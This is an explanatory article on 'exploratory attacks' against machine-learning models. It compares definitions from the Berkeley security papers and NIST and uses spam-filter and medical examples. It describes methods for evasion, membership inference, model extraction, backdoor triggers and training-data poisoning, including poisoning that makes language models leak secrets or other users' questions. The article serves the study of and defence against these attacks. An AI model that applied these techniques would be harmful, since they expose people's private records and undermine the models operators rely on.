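# Exploratory attacks: using adversarial samples to learn about a model and its training data

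## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial samples

An exploratory attack targets a machine-learning model after training, when the attacker cannot change what the model has learned. The attacker sends the model chosen inputs and either exploits its mistakes or uses its answers to learn about the model or its training data. Inputs altered to make a model err are called adversarial samples, and exploratory attacks are often described as exposing sensitive information through these errors. Judging that claim requires some understanding of how a model turns an input into an answer.

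### Training a model and querying it

In February 2026, a team led from Ehime University in Japan published a web tool that screens for weak hearts. The tool, described in *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF* (Kawakami, Doi and colleagues, 2026), looks for an ejection fraction below 40 percent. Ejection fraction is the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out when it contracts, and is normally about 50 to 70 percent. Measuring it properly takes a trained person 15 to 30 minutes with ultrasound, whereas almost any clinic can record an electrocardiogram (ECG). Using the records of 14,203 patients at Ehime University Hospital who had undergone both tests, the team fitted models that predict the ultrasound result from twelve numbers (age, sex and ten measurements that the ECG machine makes automatically).

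Those 14,203 records are the training data. Training means finding values for the model's internal numbers that make its predictions agree with the known answers. In a linear model or a neural network, these numbers are called weights. The tree-based models that the Ehime team favoured use branching rules and cut-offs instead. Once training ends, the numbers stay fixed and the model can run without the records. A visitor to the website enters twelve inputs and gets a calculation, but doesn't see any patient's record, so anything the visitor learns about the patients from the tool must come from those fixed numbers. Even learning only whether one person was in the training data would be informative, since everyone in it had a heart ultrasound at that hospital between March 2017 and June 2023.

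A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, and the class it picks is the predicted label. Most classifiers compute a number first. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* (2026) describes a proprietary network, developed with data from about 94,000 Mayo Clinic patients, that gives every ECG a confidence score between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.55995 turns the score into "positive" or "negative". A service that returns only that word returns a hard label, which omits the difference between a patient who scores 0.57 and one who scores 0.99.

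Outsiders also differ in how much access they have to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines query access as the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions, either labels or confidences. Someone with the weights can do much more, such as calculate exactly how the score responds to a small change in each input, without sending the owner any queries. NIST uses "black-box" for attackers who know little or nothing beyond the model's answers and "white-box" for those with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. "White-box" is therefore an awkward term for an attacker who is trying to find out what the training data were, and it is clearer to say whether the attacker has query access or the weights.

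The public can both use some medical models and read their code. The Cleveland Clinic runs a free site of risk calculators, most of them regression models, with 10,000 to 15,000 users a month. According to the R Consortium's *riskcalc.org* (2025), the source code of every calculator is also public. Hospitals guard the underlying records far more closely. *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* (2024) publishes the weights of a small linear ECG model but withholds the Stanford and Columbia patient data on privacy grounds. This practice assumes that the weights do not reveal the records. That seems a fair assumption for a few weights fitted to many patients, but it needs checking for a neural network with millions of weights.

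### The decision boundary

Suppose a classifier uses two features, a and b. It computes the score 3a + 4b − 10 and labels an input positive when the score is above zero. Its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes, is the straight line 3a + 4b = 10.

The point (a, b) = (4, 2) has a score of 3a + 4b − 10 = 10, so its label is positive. To reach the decision boundary, where the score is 0, it must move 3.33 if only a is reduced, or 2.5 if only b is reduced. Moving parallel to the boundary, such as by adding 4 to a and subtracting 3 from b, leaves the score at 10. The shortest path is perpendicular to the boundary, directly opposite the weight vector (3, 4). Its length is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 10/√(3² + 4²) = 2. It ends at (2.8, 0.4), where the score is 8.4 + 1.6 − 10 = 0.

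The same reasoning works for any number of features. Write the score as w·x + b, where x is the input, w the list of weights and b now stands for the constant (−10 in the example). A shift r changes the score by w·r, which can never exceed ||w|| times the length of r. To bring the score to zero, r must therefore have a length of at least

|w·x + b| / ||w||

and a shift along w achieves exactly that. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the shift itself as −(w·x + b)w / ||w||². For (4, 2) it comes to (−1.2, −1.6). Their method lengthens the final step by 2 percent to make sure of landing on the other side, which here means (2.776, 0.368), with a score of −0.2.

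Many medical risk models are logistic regressions, which turn a linear score s into a confidence with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the two-feature classifier is a logistic regression, it gives the following results for three sample points.

| Point | Score | Label | Distance to the boundary | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 10 | positive | 2.0 | 0.99995 |
| (2, 1.5) | 2 | positive | 0.4 | 0.88 |
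| (1, 1) | −3 | negative | 0.6 | 0.05 |

On the positive side of the boundary, confidence rises with distance. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives the distance, with a minus sign on the negative side, as σ⁻¹(confidence) / ||w||, where σ⁻¹ turns a confidence back into a score. Here the weight vector has length 5, so a confidence of 0.88 corresponds to a score of 2 and a distance of 2/5, or 0.4. Anyone who knows the length of the weight vector can compute the distance from the confidence, or the confidence from the distance. A service that returns only hard labels gives (4, 2) and (2, 1.5) the same answer, but an outsider can use repeated queries to measure how far each point must move before its label flips, and so recover the difference between them that the label doesn't show.

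An outsider who doesn't know ||w|| learns slightly less. Doubling all the numbers, to 6a + 8b − 20, leaves the line, the labels and the distances unchanged but raises the confidence at (2, 1.5) from 0.88 to 0.98. Distances alone therefore determine the confidences only up to one unknown factor for the whole model, though they still rank the points in the same order as the confidences do.

A deep neural network has a curved boundary in a space of thousands of dimensions, and no such formula gives an input's distance to it. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) describes the exact distance as intractable to compute. DeepFool estimates it by search. It replaces the boundary near the current point with a flat approximation, takes the shortest step to that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The true distance is at most the length of the total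 shift.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues proposed that confidence would still track distance to the boundary in such networks, because networks behave almost linearly close to the data. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this relationship in image classifiers trained to resist adversarial samples. For 10,000 test images, they estimated the distance to the boundary and compared it with the logit margin, the gap between the network's two highest raw scores. Distance and margin correlated strongly in most of the networks, at up to 0.86, but clearly less well in two. The relationship is harder to assess in networks without such training, because practically every image lies close to the boundary and the distances may mean little.

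Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a prediction survives six mild changes to an image, including a small rotation, blur and JPEG compression. In every family of models they tried, this stability was worse than confidence at identifying wrong predictions on unaltered images. Their explanation is that a label can flip only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the size of the change in the logits, and the ordinary output already contains the margin. But stability was better at separating attacked images from clean ones, scoring 0.83 against 0.37 for confidence on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study concerns errors, and mild generic changes do not follow the shortest path to the boundary, so it does not settle how much a careful distance measurement would add. It does suggest that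 in deep networks distance and confidence overlap heavily but are not interchangeable.

Overfitting also affects what a model's answers can reveal. An overfitted model has learned the quirks of its training records as well as the patterns they share with other data. Because it was trained to classify those records correctly, it tends to be more confident about them than about comparable records it was not trained on, and to place them farther from the decision boundary.

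Overfitting usually shows up as a drop in performance on new data, though such a drop can have other causes. One of the Ehime models, a random forest that predicted the ejection fraction as a number, explained 68 percent of the variation between patients without atrial fibrillation at its home hospital but 22 percent at a second hospital. The second hospital's patients were also about ten years older on average, so overfitting cannot be the only cause.

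### Adversarial samples and crafted queries

In the strict sense, an adversarial sample is a real input that the model labelled correctly until someone changed it slightly, making the model's label wrong while the correct label stayed the same. Moving (4, 2) to (2.776, 0.368) changes the model's label, but the result is an adversarial sample only if the correct label stays the same, which depends on facts outside the classifier. If the numbers describe a patient, and a patient with the new values really would be healthy, the new label is correct. The shift of about 2 is also too large to count as slight on this scale.

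Slight changes to an image can be enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard network that labels 94.78 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. When an attacker may alter each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, accuracy falls to 0 percent, because a set of attacks found a change that caused an error for every picture the network had got right. They propose a geometric explanation. The images that the network confidently puts in one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, against about 10 for natural photographs of that class, so the region for "cat" fills nearly all of image space and every picture of a dog lies next to it. Across 18 networks, robustness rose as the number of dimensions occupied by these confidently classified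 images fell, which fits the explanation but does not prove it.

An attacker does not always need the target model's weights or a new calculation for each image. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a single pathology model to compute one faint noise pattern, then added it unchanged to tissue images given to other models. On one dataset, the accuracy of a model not used to design the pattern fell from 92.75 to 46.89 percent. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed that several leading commercial chatbots that accept pictures have the same weakness and misread subtly altered images.

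Researchers disagree about what counts as an adversarial example. Goodfellow coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper that introduced such examples. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he noted that the field has no standard definition and that his own usage had widened. He now counts any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including his photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model could tag only as "material". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt the same wide definition and sort attackers by how freely they can choose inputs, from changes that no human could detect to inputs with no constraints. *SoK* (2024), a paper on what attackers know about their targets, keeps both the narrow and wide senses and calls an adversarial example "grounded" when its maker started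 from a benign sample. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise instead, and adjusted it until a network classified the resulting pictures with over 90 percent confidence.

All these definitions, wide or narrow, involve a mistake by the model, but an attacker who wants information may not need one. A crafted query is any input chosen for what the answer will reveal. It can be an unaltered patient record, sent to see how confident the model is about it. It need not look like real data, since a person probing a website usually has no onlooker to deceive. Goodfellow makes the same distinction, treating the use of queries to train a copy of a model as model theft, a separate problem from adversarial examples. Someone who wanted to copy the two-feature classifier could locate the line 3a + 4b = 10 by sending points on either side of it and noting the labels, even if every label were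 correct.

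## What the term "exploratory attack" means

The term "exploratory attack" comes from security researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who used it for attacks that don't interfere with a model's training. Between 2006 and 2011, they and their collaborators defined it three times, each time describing differently what the attacker does instead. Later authors adopted different versions. Mapping a classifier's decision boundary without causing any errors is an exploratory attack under some definitions but not others.

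### The Berkeley definitions

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, were mainly concerned with spam filters and with intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic for signs of a break-in. They sorted attacks on such systems along three axes:

- **Influence.** Causative attacks alter training through control over the training data. Exploratory attacks do not.
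- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets hostile input labelled as normal (a false negative). An availability attack causes so many errors, in both directions, that the system becomes unusable.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a few. In an indiscriminate attack, any success will do.

In this first version, exploratory attackers probe the system or analyse it offline "to discover information". They fairly clearly want this information for the goals that the paper lists, which are to find an intrusion that the system permits or a set of points that it misclassifies. If a filter returns "Request denied", for example, an attacker can use probes to map which inputs it accepts. An attacker with no idea of the boundary's shape could need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, but one who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few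 well-chosen ones. The paper mentions attacks that make a learner reveal information about its internal state, but has no category of security violation for them.

Four years later, in *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) shortened the definition to attacks that "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training". The new definition omitted discovering information, although probing remained an optional technique.

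The 2010 paper illustrates the categories with a spam filter. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message made of the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", and waits for the filter to retrain on it. In an exploratory integrity attack, the spammer cannot influence training and has to disguise the spam itself, for instance by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms.

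The example of an exploratory availability attack fits the 2010 definition badly, and counts as exploratory only because it does not interfere with training. The attacker sends spam with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills with bounce messages, vacation replies and angry demands to stop. None of these messages is spam, so a filter that lets them through makes no mistake, and the attacker learns nothing.

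*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) returned to the 2006 wording and extended it. In the extended version, exploratory attackers probe a detector, or use other techniques, "to discover information about it or its training data". The paper also adds privacy as a third security violation, in which the attacker uses a filter's responses to infer confidential information used to train it.

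The mention of training data brought in privacy violations, in which an attacker uses the classifier to learn about its training data, harming the people whose records it learned from. In the 2010 paper, an attacker might already know the training data and use them to work out how the classifier behaves, so the data are kept secret to protect the classifier. The part of the 2011 paper headed "Exploratory attacks" is still almost entirely about evasion, which the paper describes as the most frequently studied kind. The paper discusses privacy separately and states that both exploratory and causative attacks can violate it.

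### The attacker-defender game

Both later papers also describe attacks as a game between an attacker and a defender. In the 2010 version, an exploratory attack goes as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure, H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure, A_E, for producing the inputs that the finished model will face.
3. A training set X comes from a distribution P_T, which the attacker cannot influence.
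4. Training produces the classifier f = H(X).
5. The attacker's procedure produces a distribution of inputs, P_E = A_E(X, f), using whatever the attacker knows about X and f.
6. A set E of inputs x, with true labels y, comes from P_E. The defender pays the total of C(x, f(x), y) over all of E, where C is the cost of giving input x the label f(x) when the true label is y.

In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses a procedure A_T at step 2. This procedure determines the training distribution P_T, so the attacker can use it to make f a bad classifier. An exploratory attacker cannot choose A_T and has to look for inputs that f, as it is, handles badly.

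At step 5, the attacker may know anything from very little to everything about X and f. Attackers commonly query the classifier and use its labels, which Barreno and colleagues call a probing attack. Probing is not essential to an exploratory attack, because some attackers know enough about the data and the algorithm to find damaging inputs without queries.

Step 6 measures success only by how the model labels inputs. Suppose the two-feature classifier with the boundary 3a + 4b = 10 is a spam filter, and the defender's cost is 1 for each wrong label and 0 for each right one. A spammer who disguises a message by moving it from (4, 2) to (2.776, 0.368) gets it past the filter, which adds a cost of 1. An attacker who locates the boundary from correctly labelled points, or discovers whose messages were in the training set, adds no cost. No choice of cost function C would count what these attackers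 learn, because C depends only on an input and its labels.

The 2011 game has the same gap, since it ends by comparing predictions with true labels. Huang and colleagues call privacy violations "qualitatively different" from the other two kinds and discuss them outside the game. Their example of an exploratory privacy attack does not need a classifier. Suppose a hospital answers queries about the average ejection fraction of five patients, adding a little random noise to each answer. The attacker knows that four of the values are 60, 55, 62 and 58. For every possible fifth value, the attacker simulates the hospital's answers, then queries the real system several times and picks the value whose simulated answers best match the real ones. If the real answers centre on 54, the fifth value is 35, since (60 + 55 + 62 + 58 + 35)/5 = 54, and the fifth patient has a weak heart. The attacker has learned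 a confidential medical fact without causing a misclassification or using an adversarial sample. Huang and colleagues describe this attack to show that enough noise defeats it.

A causative attacker can pursue the same goal by planting training records that make the model reveal something about the others. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes both causative and exploratory privacy attacks on a detector of malicious PDF files. The exploratory attack is the same except that the attacker doesn't inject PDFs into the training data. An attacker's influence over training is therefore separate from the kind of harm they do. With privacy included, the three axes give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 classes of attack.

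### Rival usages

The broadest usage covers everything an attacker can do to a model after training. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* calls an attack exploratory if it targets the classification phase. *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems* still used the word this way in 2024, for attackers who can influence testing data. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) also limits exploratory attacks to testing data but, like the 2010 Berkeley paper, defines their purpose as misclassification.

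In a narrower usage, the term covers only attacks that gather information. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) lists evasion, poisoning and exploratory attacks as separate scenarios. In the exploratory scenario, the attacker has black-box access and tries to learn as much as possible about the learning algorithm and the patterns in the training data. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) makes the same division. It lists the attacker's possible targets as the model's parameters, its hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers) and its training data, and treats adversarial examples as a form of evasion. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes the same purpose for exploratory attacks and calls the querying involved "reverse engineering".

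Others use the term for probing a model in order to evade it later. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) describes attackers who first gather information about a system and then use that information to craft samples that get past it. *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud*, a review of attacks on hosted models, defines exploratory attacks as attempts to evade a model in use, with no mention of gathering information. It lists model extraction, the copying of a model through queries, as a separate kind of attack. Its definition has almost nothing in common with the one Chakraborty and colleagues give.

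| Meaning of "exploratory" | Includes evasion? | Includes learning about the model or its data? | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any attack that leaves training alone | Yes | Yes | *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* |
| Exploiting misclassifications without affecting training | Yes | Only as an optional step | Barreno and colleagues, 2010 |
| Gathering information | No | Yes | Chakraborty and colleagues |
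| Probing in order to evade | Yes | As preparation | *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* |
| Evasion | Yes | No | *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* |

At least one usage contradicts the original. *Defending the Defender* (2023) says an exploratory attacker "either changes the model itself or captures its learning parameters", but every Berkeley definition rules out changing the model through its training.

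Evasion and information gathering are also harder to separate in practice than a list of attack types suggests. Chakraborty and colleagues describe an attacker who queries a model, trains a substitute on the answers, uses the substitute to craft adversarial samples, and then sends those samples to the original model. They discuss the whole sequence under attacks that force wrong outputs, not under exploratory attacks, even though the queries gather information and the final step is evasion.

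An attacker can also evade a classifier with fairly little information about it. Huang and colleagues report search methods for classifiers in which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear classifiers are the simplest case. For some measures of how much an input is altered, the methods find an almost minimal change that evades the classifier, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. They do this without reconstructing the boundary between the classes, and for linear classifiers one of them needs fewer queries than an earlier technique that reconstructs the boundary first. An attacker who only wants to get a message through can therefore save effort by not learning the rest of the model.

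### The claim that misclassification exposes information

The popular definition appears in an article in Analytics India Magazine, according to which an exploratory attack makes a model misclassify adversarial samples, "which results in exposing the sensitive information" held in the model and its training data. The article summarises work by researchers at three universities, apparently *A survey on security threats and defensive techniques of machine learning* (2018), whose abstract sorts defences into the same four groups as the article.

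The magazine's sentence seems to merge two Berkeley definitions. The 2010 version defines exploratory attacks by misclassification, and the 2011 version says their goal is information about the model and its training data. Joining the two with "or" would describe exploratory attacks fairly well, since some exploit a model's mistakes and others extract information from it. The magazine instead joins them with "results in", which makes one the cause of the other.

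This is wrong as a definition, because misclassifying an input and leaking information can each occur without the other. When a disguised spam message reaches an inbox, the spammer benefits from a misclassification but may learn nothing about anyone's data. In the hospital example, the attacker learns a patient's test result although nothing was misclassified. Some misclassifications may still leak information, but that depends on the model and the attack and has to be shown for each case.

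The article also combines the three axes into a single list of seven attacks: causative, exploratory, integrity, availability, privacy violation, targeted and indiscriminate. Every attack can be classified on all three axes, so it belongs to several of these categories at once. For example, disguising one particular spam message is an exploratory, targeted attack on integrity. The list describes exploratory attacks and privacy violation attacks in nearly the same way, as obtaining sensitive information from training data and models, so a reader could easily conclude that exploratory attacks are privacy attacks by definition.

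### NIST's categories and a working definition

NIST's current taxonomy avoids the problem by not using "exploratory" as a category. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) groups attacks mainly by the harm they do. For predictive models such as classifiers, evasion and several forms of poisoning are integrity violations. Privacy compromises are model extraction, membership inference, data reconstruction and property inference (learning general facts about the training data, such as the proportion of women in it). The stage at which an attack takes place is one of five criteria for describing it, along with the type of AI system and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

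Grouping attacks by harm can separate some that look identical from outside. The 2010 Berkeley paper treats an algorithm for reverse engineering a classifier as an exploratory integrity attack, because the purpose is to find a harmful input that the classifier will accept. NIST classifies model extraction as a privacy attack. The queries might be the same in both cases, and the model's owner might not be able to tell which attack was intended.

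NIST lists backdoor poisoning among the privacy compromises for generative models, which produce text or images. In backdoor poisoning, an attacker plants training examples that make the model respond to a hidden trigger. This classification supports Huang and colleagues' point that privacy attacks can be causative.

From here on, an exploratory attack means an attack on a trained model that does not influence its training. Nearly all the definitions share this condition. The harm is classified separately, as evasion if the attacker gets a harmful or altered input past the model by having it misclassified, or as a privacy violation if the attacker learns confidential information about the model or its training data. Because this definition does not require an exploratory attack to reveal anything, evidence is needed to determine whether one does.

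The term is so broad that it doesn't specify the attacker's goal. A hospital told that its model is vulnerable to exploratory attacks does not know whether to expect wrong diagnoses or leaked records. Limiting the term to information gathering would remove that ambiguity and bring it closer to the ordinary meaning of "explore". But the label would then depend on the attacker's intentions, which are hard to classify when an attacker uses the same queries to copy a model and then to evade it.

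The 2010 definition suits a spam filter, whose operator worries mostly about errors. It does not obviously cover a crafted query that the model labels correctly. The definition of exploratory attacks as preparation for evasion fits many actual campaigns against filters but omits attackers who have no interest in evasion. NIST's categories help an operator identify which harm to guard against, but the operator needs a separate label to show whether the attacker interfered with training. The broad definition makes that distinction directly, but the distinction is less clear for a model that keeps retraining on the inputs it receives, because a query may later become training data.

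## How exploratory attacks differ from poisoning, evasion and other attacks

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its staff's email. A spammer might want to get past the filter, sabotage it, copy it or find out what the email contained. At least eight kinds of attack serve these purposes, and they differ in when the spammer acts, what they act on, what they gain and what the company could notice. Poisoning and backdoors influence training, so they are causative. The other six, including evasion, do not influence it, so they are exploratory under the definition adopted above.

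### Eight attacks on one spam filter

A spammer can poison any filter that learns from incoming mail. Barreno and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how strongly it suggests spam. Their attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary. The owner correctly labels them as spam, so the filter learns that ordinary words suggest spam and starts blocking genuine email. Even a plain spelling dictionary made the filter block about 10 percent of genuine email, enough to make it unusable. NIST points out that owners can usually spot such indiscriminate damage in their routine accuracy figures. They are much less likely to spot an attack on a single email this way, such as when a spammer tries to block a competitor's bid by sending spam that contains only words the bid probably contains.

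Attackers can also poison training data indirectly. Developers of malware detectors often take their training labels from VirusTotal, a site that runs uploaded files through many antivirus engines. *Trust under siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who add tiny malicious-looking patterns to harmless Android apps. The patterns fool the engines' trained classifiers into labeling the apps as malware, and the wrong labels end up in the data other people use to train their detectors.

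The spammer plants a backdoor by getting emails that contain an odd string, say "qz-4471", into the training data with the label "legitimate". The filter learns to associate the string with legitimate email, so any later spam that contains it gets through. The spammer therefore has to control both some training emails and the spam itself. Routine tests don't reveal the backdoor, because no test email contains the string. In an evasion attack, the spammer doesn't tamper with the training data and only rewords the spam until the filter accepts it.

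In the remaining attacks, the spammer seeks information. In membership inference, the spammer already has a copy of an email and wants to know whether the filter was trained on it, which would show that someone at the company had received it. In model inversion, the spammer has no particular email and searches for text that the filter scores as typical of the company's mail, which might include the names of clients. In model extraction, the spammer collects enough of the filter's answers to train a copy. In a real example, a public vulnerability notice warned that anyone could copy one of Proofpoint's spam classifiers from the scores it left in email headers, then use the copy to craft emails that score well. Proofpoint replied in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that its customers commonly use that classifier together with a second scoring service.

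A side channel is a physical trace of the computation, such as its running time or power use. NIST cites researchers who recovered simple neural networks from electromagnetic emissions. Finally, the spammer might steal the filter's file and read it, without sending any queries or causing any misclassifications. SpamBayes stores a score for every word in its training email, so the file also lists the words in the staff's correspondence.

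| Attack | When the spammer acts | What the spammer touches | What the spammer gains | What the company could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Before training or between rounds of it | Training emails or their labels | Blocked email, or spam that gets through | Lower accuracy, unless the attack concerns only a few emails |
| Backdoor | Before training and again afterwards | Training emails, then the spam | A password for any spam | Odd training emails, but nothing in routine tests |
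| Evasion | After training | The spam | Delivery of the spam | The delivered spam, and perhaps failed attempts |
| Membership inference | After training | Queries | Whether the filter trained on a given email | One ordinary query, or many near-identical ones if the filter returns hard labels |
| Model inversion | After training | Queries or weights | Typical content of the training email | Many strange queries, or none if the spammer has the weights |
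| Model extraction | After training | Queries, or answers collected elsewhere | A copy of the filter | A large volume of queries |
| Side channel | While the filter runs | The hardware, or measurements of it | Information about the model, its inputs or its training data | Someone with access to the machine |
| Inspecting stolen weights | After training | A stolen file | Whatever the weights contain | The theft, then nothing |

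Influence over training is separate from the kind of harm done, so attackers can combine the two in ways that lists of attacks leave out. For example, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), adapts a grid from earlier work that sorts attacks by what the attacker controls and what the attacker wants. The box for attackers who control training data and want private information is empty. The survey also lists "exploratory attack" as another name for model stealing, a narrower meaning than any described above.

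### Poisoning that increases leakage

An attacker can also use poisoning to learn about a model's training data. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* that someone who can add to a training set can make the trained model reveal more about other people's records.

Their simplest case involves a filter that labels each message by a majority vote of the five most similar messages in its training data. The spammer has a legitimate email and wants to know whether the company trained on it. Before training, the spammer plants four exact copies, two labelled legitimate and two labelled spam, plus a near copy labelled spam. If the original is in the training data, it votes alongside the four exact copies, and "legitimate" wins 3–2. If it is absent, the near copy takes the fifth place and "spam" wins 3–2. A single query with the email then shows whether it was in the training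 data, provided that no other training message is as similar to it as the near copy. Here the misclassification does reveal private information, but only because the spammer planted those messages in the training data.

Neural networks don't classify by vote, so Tramèr and colleagues planted several copies of a record, all with the same wrong label. They tested this on models trained on the planted copies and 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One target was a picture of a ship. Without the copies, models gave the correct label a confidence of at least 99.99 percent if they had trained on the picture and at least 99.98 percent if they had not, so an attacker could not tell the cases apart. With 16 mislabelled copies, confidence in the correct label was between 0.4 and 28.5 percent for models that had also trained on the correctly labelled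 original, and at most 2.4 percent for the others. Confidence above 2.4 percent therefore showed that a model had trained on the original. The models almost certainly mislabelled the ship in both cases, so the attacker relied on the confidence rather than the predicted label.

Correctly labelled copies would have been useless, because the models would then have recognised the ship with or without the original in their training data. The wrong labels make the original an exception, so the model has to change more to fit it.

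With eight mislabelled copies of each target, the attack found 59 percent of the members while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of non-members. Without poisoning, it found 7 percent. The pictures that had been hardest to identify lost the most protection. Among the hardest 5 percent, four copies raised the share found from 0.1 to 43 percent, so even people with unremarkable records may not be safe.

The model's owner might notice a drop in accuracy. When the researchers attacked 250 pictures at once, they used up to 4,000 mislabelled copies, and accuracy on new pictures fell from 92 to 88 percent. An attacker interested in one record needs only a handful of copies and would presumably do much less damage, though anyone checking the labels could find them. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a version in which the planted records carry correct labels. It measures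 success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, where 0.5 is guessing. In one test the AUC rose from 0.578 to 0.870, while the model's accuracy fell only from 86.1 to 83.7 percent. *Chameleon* (2023) adapts the poisoning to services that return only the predicted label, without confidence scores.

Poisoning also undermines some joint training schemes. Two hospitals might train a shared model using cryptography that hides each hospital's records from the other. Tramèr and colleagues simulated a dishonest partner who supplies half the data and gives every record the same label. The partner could then identify half of the other side's records while wrongly flagging 3 percent of non-members. Without poisoning, identifying as many meant wrongly flagging 24 percent. The cryptography doesn't prevent this because it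 protects the records only during training, and the leak comes from the finished model.

Language models can also leak their training text. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the format of a secret, such as a social security number in an employee record, but has never seen the record. The attacker plants similar records with random numbers, each preceded by a short string that makes ordinary training lower the probability of those numbers. When the model also trains on the real record, the real number becomes the only likely completion. This attack recovered up to 86 percent of the secrets, though the attacker needed a substitute model with the same architecture to compute the strings. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model, stopped the models from generating the secrets. But at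 privacy settings that left the model usable, an attacker who could query the probability the model assigned to each candidate number still recovered them.

Some attackers don't need to touch the victim's data. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), the attacker poisons a pre-trained model and then loses control of it. After the victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean data, membership inference works better than it would have without the poisoning. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes the victim's fine-tuned model reproduce questions from the fine-tuning data when it receives a secret instruction.

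All of these attacks influence training, so they are causative privacy attacks under the working definition, although the final query alone would look like an exploratory attack. The distinction matters in practice because an owner who measures leakage on a cleanly trained model will underestimate what an attacker with access to the training data could learn.

*TabPATE* (2026) reports an attack that is harder to classify. The user puts labelled examples into a language model's prompt instead of training a model, and the language model infers the pattern from them. Adding 20 mislabelled copies of a target to the prompt raised the average AUC of membership inference from 0.73 to 0.96. No weights changed, so the attack is exploratory under a definition based on training, but causative under one based on the examples a model learns from. Under either definition, the remedy is for the user to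 control who can add examples.

### Services that retrain on their users' queries

Causative attacks, like exploratory ones, can happen after a system is in use, so timing does not separate the two. In all three real poisoning incidents that NIST describes, attackers could poison a system in use because it kept learning from what it received. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of learning from Twitter users. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to teach its filter to accept their later messages. Attackers also uploaded many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which led VirusTotal to misclassify the family.

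A spammer who only wants to probe a spam filter may poison it by accident if the filter is retrained on messages it receives. Suppose the spammer sends 50 variants of a message to locate the decision boundary, and the company later adds them to the training data as spam. Retraining may then move the boundary and make the spammer's measurements out of date.

Retraining on queries can also expose other users' questions. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies companies that fine-tune (further train) a language model on conversations with their users. The attacker first asks the chatbot for a question about some topic, such as matrices, then asks it that question in a separate conversation. Both exchanges look like normal use. If the company trains on them, the model learns to answer requests for a question with questions from its training data. The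 attacker repeats the request after the update and collects questions that other people asked.

In the main experiments, the attacker added 100 records to 5,040 genuine ones. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, reproduced 2.38 percent of other users' maths questions almost word for word without poisoning, and 3.49 percent after the attacker had planted conversations. The figure was 8.44 percent when contributors could submit finished transcripts, and so write the chatbot's side as well. Across four models and two datasets, planted conversations always increased this kind of leakage, by 8 to 61 percent.

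These effects are modest, and the "private" questions were maths and coding problems from public datasets. Training only on the chatbot's replies, not the users' questions, also reduced the leakage. But screening the submitted transcripts helped little. The most effective filter that Furukawa and Oprea tried caught 39 percent of the planted examples, and most of what it flagged had not been planted.

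Some authors call any attack on the classification phase exploratory, which would include querying a finished chatbot that is later trained on its users' messages. The Berkeley definitions exclude this case as soon as a query influences training, whatever the sender intended. The simplest solution is to apply the terms to one version of a model at a time, so that the same message can be exploratory against the current version and causative against a later version trained on it. The operator needs to know which term applies, because training on queries gives every user some control over the model, while only logging them does not.

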